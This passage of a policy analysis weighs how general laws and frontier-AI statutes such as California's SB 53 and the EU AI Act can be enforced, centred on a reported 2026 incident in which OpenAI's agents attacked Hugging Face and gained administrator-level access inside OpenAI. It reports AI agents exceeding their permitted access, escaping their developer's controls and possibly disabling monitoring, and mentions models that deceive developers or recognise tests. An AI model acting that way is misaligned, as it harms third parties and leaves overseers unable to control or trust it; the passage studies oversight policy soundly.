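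In September the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches during the year. In the framework it published in May to satisfy the law, OpenAI had promised to put every new model into one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini reported that OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It had assessed them under its separate Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it complied, and that the May document describes how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

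This dispute shows a strength of SB 53. Anyone can compare a published framework with a published model report, so the watchdog needed no leaked documents. The state would not have to prove that customers read the framework or that anyone was hurt. But a missing entry is about the easiest breach to spot. If a developer assigned a low tier after a careless test, its report would still look complete.

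SB 53 was much less useful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the act, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis, so the new law, like many older ones, was not triggered.

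The act covers one danger that the older laws miss. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt. This duty applies only if the behaviour greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. An AI law can therefore meet the subject-matter and trigger conditions, but only for the events its drafters chose to include.

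California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not its AI law, SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because the department's *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* points out that the Unfair Competition Law makes a violation of any other law "independently actionable".

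That rule might also help the state act against smaller developers, which SB 53 requires to report incidents but does not penalise for failing to do so. The state could try to enforce this duty, which only SB 53 creates, through the older Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. But a court might decide that the legislature meant to spare these developers.

### Officials still have to find out

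Giving an AI law its own penalties does little to solve the problem of proof. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. A reporting duty would not have helped during those days, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

Officials also struggled to get information after the attack. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California says its subpoenas produced little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Four months after the attack, the state was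 still arguing over how many incidents there had been.

Europe's stronger powers don't guarantee that incidents reach the authorities either. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the break-in at the Australian Medicare site. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be partly to blame, because the duty to report depends on how one reads the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Act defines such incidents mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer can argue that an intrusion with none of these results does not count.

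The Commission's powers to demand documents and test models could compensate for poor reporting, but they were only four months old by early December. Their effectiveness will also depend on the Commission's staff, because even with every test result, someone has to be able to tell whether the tests were hard enough.

Illinois will rely on private auditors for much of this work. According to the technology distributor Carahsoft, auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days.

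Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal scheme that would address several of these weaknesses. Developers' frameworks would have to meet federal standards, and government examiners would check the companies with help from accredited private verifiers. In the final phase, the government would assign a verifier to each type of risk. A verifier that doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract has less reason to overlook a bad result. However, the scheme would need many expert staff, and Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

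### The case for relying on older laws

California makes a good argument for borrowed enforcement in its complaint, which says that the state's laws against harming and deceiving the public are not new, even if OpenAI's technology is (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). Bonta sued about four months after the attack. If the legislature had amended SB 53 instead, any new penalty would normally have applied only to later incidents.

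General laws are also less likely to become outdated. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. Unlike a ban on unfair business practices, SB 53 has a computing threshold. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as O'Melveny explains. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall below the threshold.

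Tests for dangerous capabilities are changing quickly. A statute that required today's best test could make developers keep running it after their models had learned to recognise the test. Privacy and consumer regulators already know how to investigate companies and defend their decisions in court. In the United States, older laws may also be safer from repeal. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress could override SB 53 while leaving general consumer law alone.

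These are good reasons to keep the older laws available, but they don't remove the need for new ones. Speed helps only when an older law covers the conduct. California could sue quickly because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. It would have had much weaker grounds to sue if OpenAI had quietly skipped a weapons test. A privacy regulator has experience with personal data but may have nobody who can judge an experiment on pathogens.

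Broad laws are also uncertain. Bonta compared AI with cars and toys, and summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to Barmann. But carmakers and toymakers have detailed safety standards that specify the proper safeguards. OpenAI can argue that nuisance law never specified how to confine an experimental agent, and the courts may take years to decide.

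Legislators can avoid writing immature tests into law by requiring companies to disclose and follow their own methods. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's technology department must also recommend updates to SB 53 every year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). But this flexibility lets developers write modest rules for themselves. Ziosi and colleagues want California to improve outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

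### Smaller repairs

A government that isn't ready to write a full AI law could still fix the worst weaknesses of borrowed enforcement. Four changes look most useful.

| Repair | Subject matter | Trigger | Reach | Proof | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger residual penalty | Only if the AI rule contains the duty | Only if the AI rule contains the duty | No | No | Yes |
| A fineable duty to answer questions | Yes, if officials can ask about any serious danger | Yes, refusal is enough | Yes, if it covers internal models | Yes | Yes, if the fine grows daily |
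| Incident reports that don't depend on leaked data | Yes, for incidents | Yes, if near misses count | Yes, if it covers internal models | Partly | Only with an adequate fine |
| Power to suspend a service | No | No | Public services only | No | Yes |

**A larger residual penalty** would suit China, whose AI rules already contain some binding duties but no meaningful fine of their own. If the chance of punishment is 10%, it would take a fine of $42 million to deter the $4.2 million saving and $2.8 billion to deter the early launch. The second fine is 14% of the developer's $20 billion revenue, far above even Europe's maximum, so raising the fine is unlikely to be enough on its own.

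**A duty to answer officials' questions, backed by fines,** is probably the best value of the four. Officials could ask which tests a company ran, who ran them and what they found. A refusal is easy to prove, as Australia's online safety regulator found in its long dispute with X Corp. The penalty should grow each day the company stays silent, because a company could simply pay a single small fine and keep its answers secret. Australian law allows penalties of A$825,000 a day for some unanswered notices. At that rate, about eight days of silence would cost more than the test.

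A law also needs to penalize false answers, as the EU's does. Officials also have to know when to ask. California partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to send it a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to National Law Review. Officials could also regularly send every developer the same questions, without having to suspect anyone first.

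A broader reporting duty would cover dangerous events even when no personal data leaked. OpenAI has proposed a version of this for California. According to Constantin, the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and monitoring would help developers notice incidents they now miss.

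But it does not cover everything that worries officials. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Such access may put no other organisation's secrets at risk, but agents that can take over their developer's systems may be able to switch off the monitoring. A better definition would include any serious escape from a developer's controls, even if the developer stopped it in time. The fine should be for late or missing reports, because fining companies for the incident itself would give them a reason to hide what they find.

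**The power to suspend a service** can be a strong deterrent even when fines are small. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department ordered the driverless taxi company Waymo off the state's freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations. Lansing reports that Waymo then took its cars off highways in its other markets. Waymo was planning to expand abroad and had a reputation for safety to protect, so it may have been unusually willing to cooperate. A developer that sells a chatbot to millions of people would have similar reasons to act quickly.

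If a company uses a model only internally, officials would need legal authority to order it to stop running the model, and access to its computing records to check that it had obeyed.
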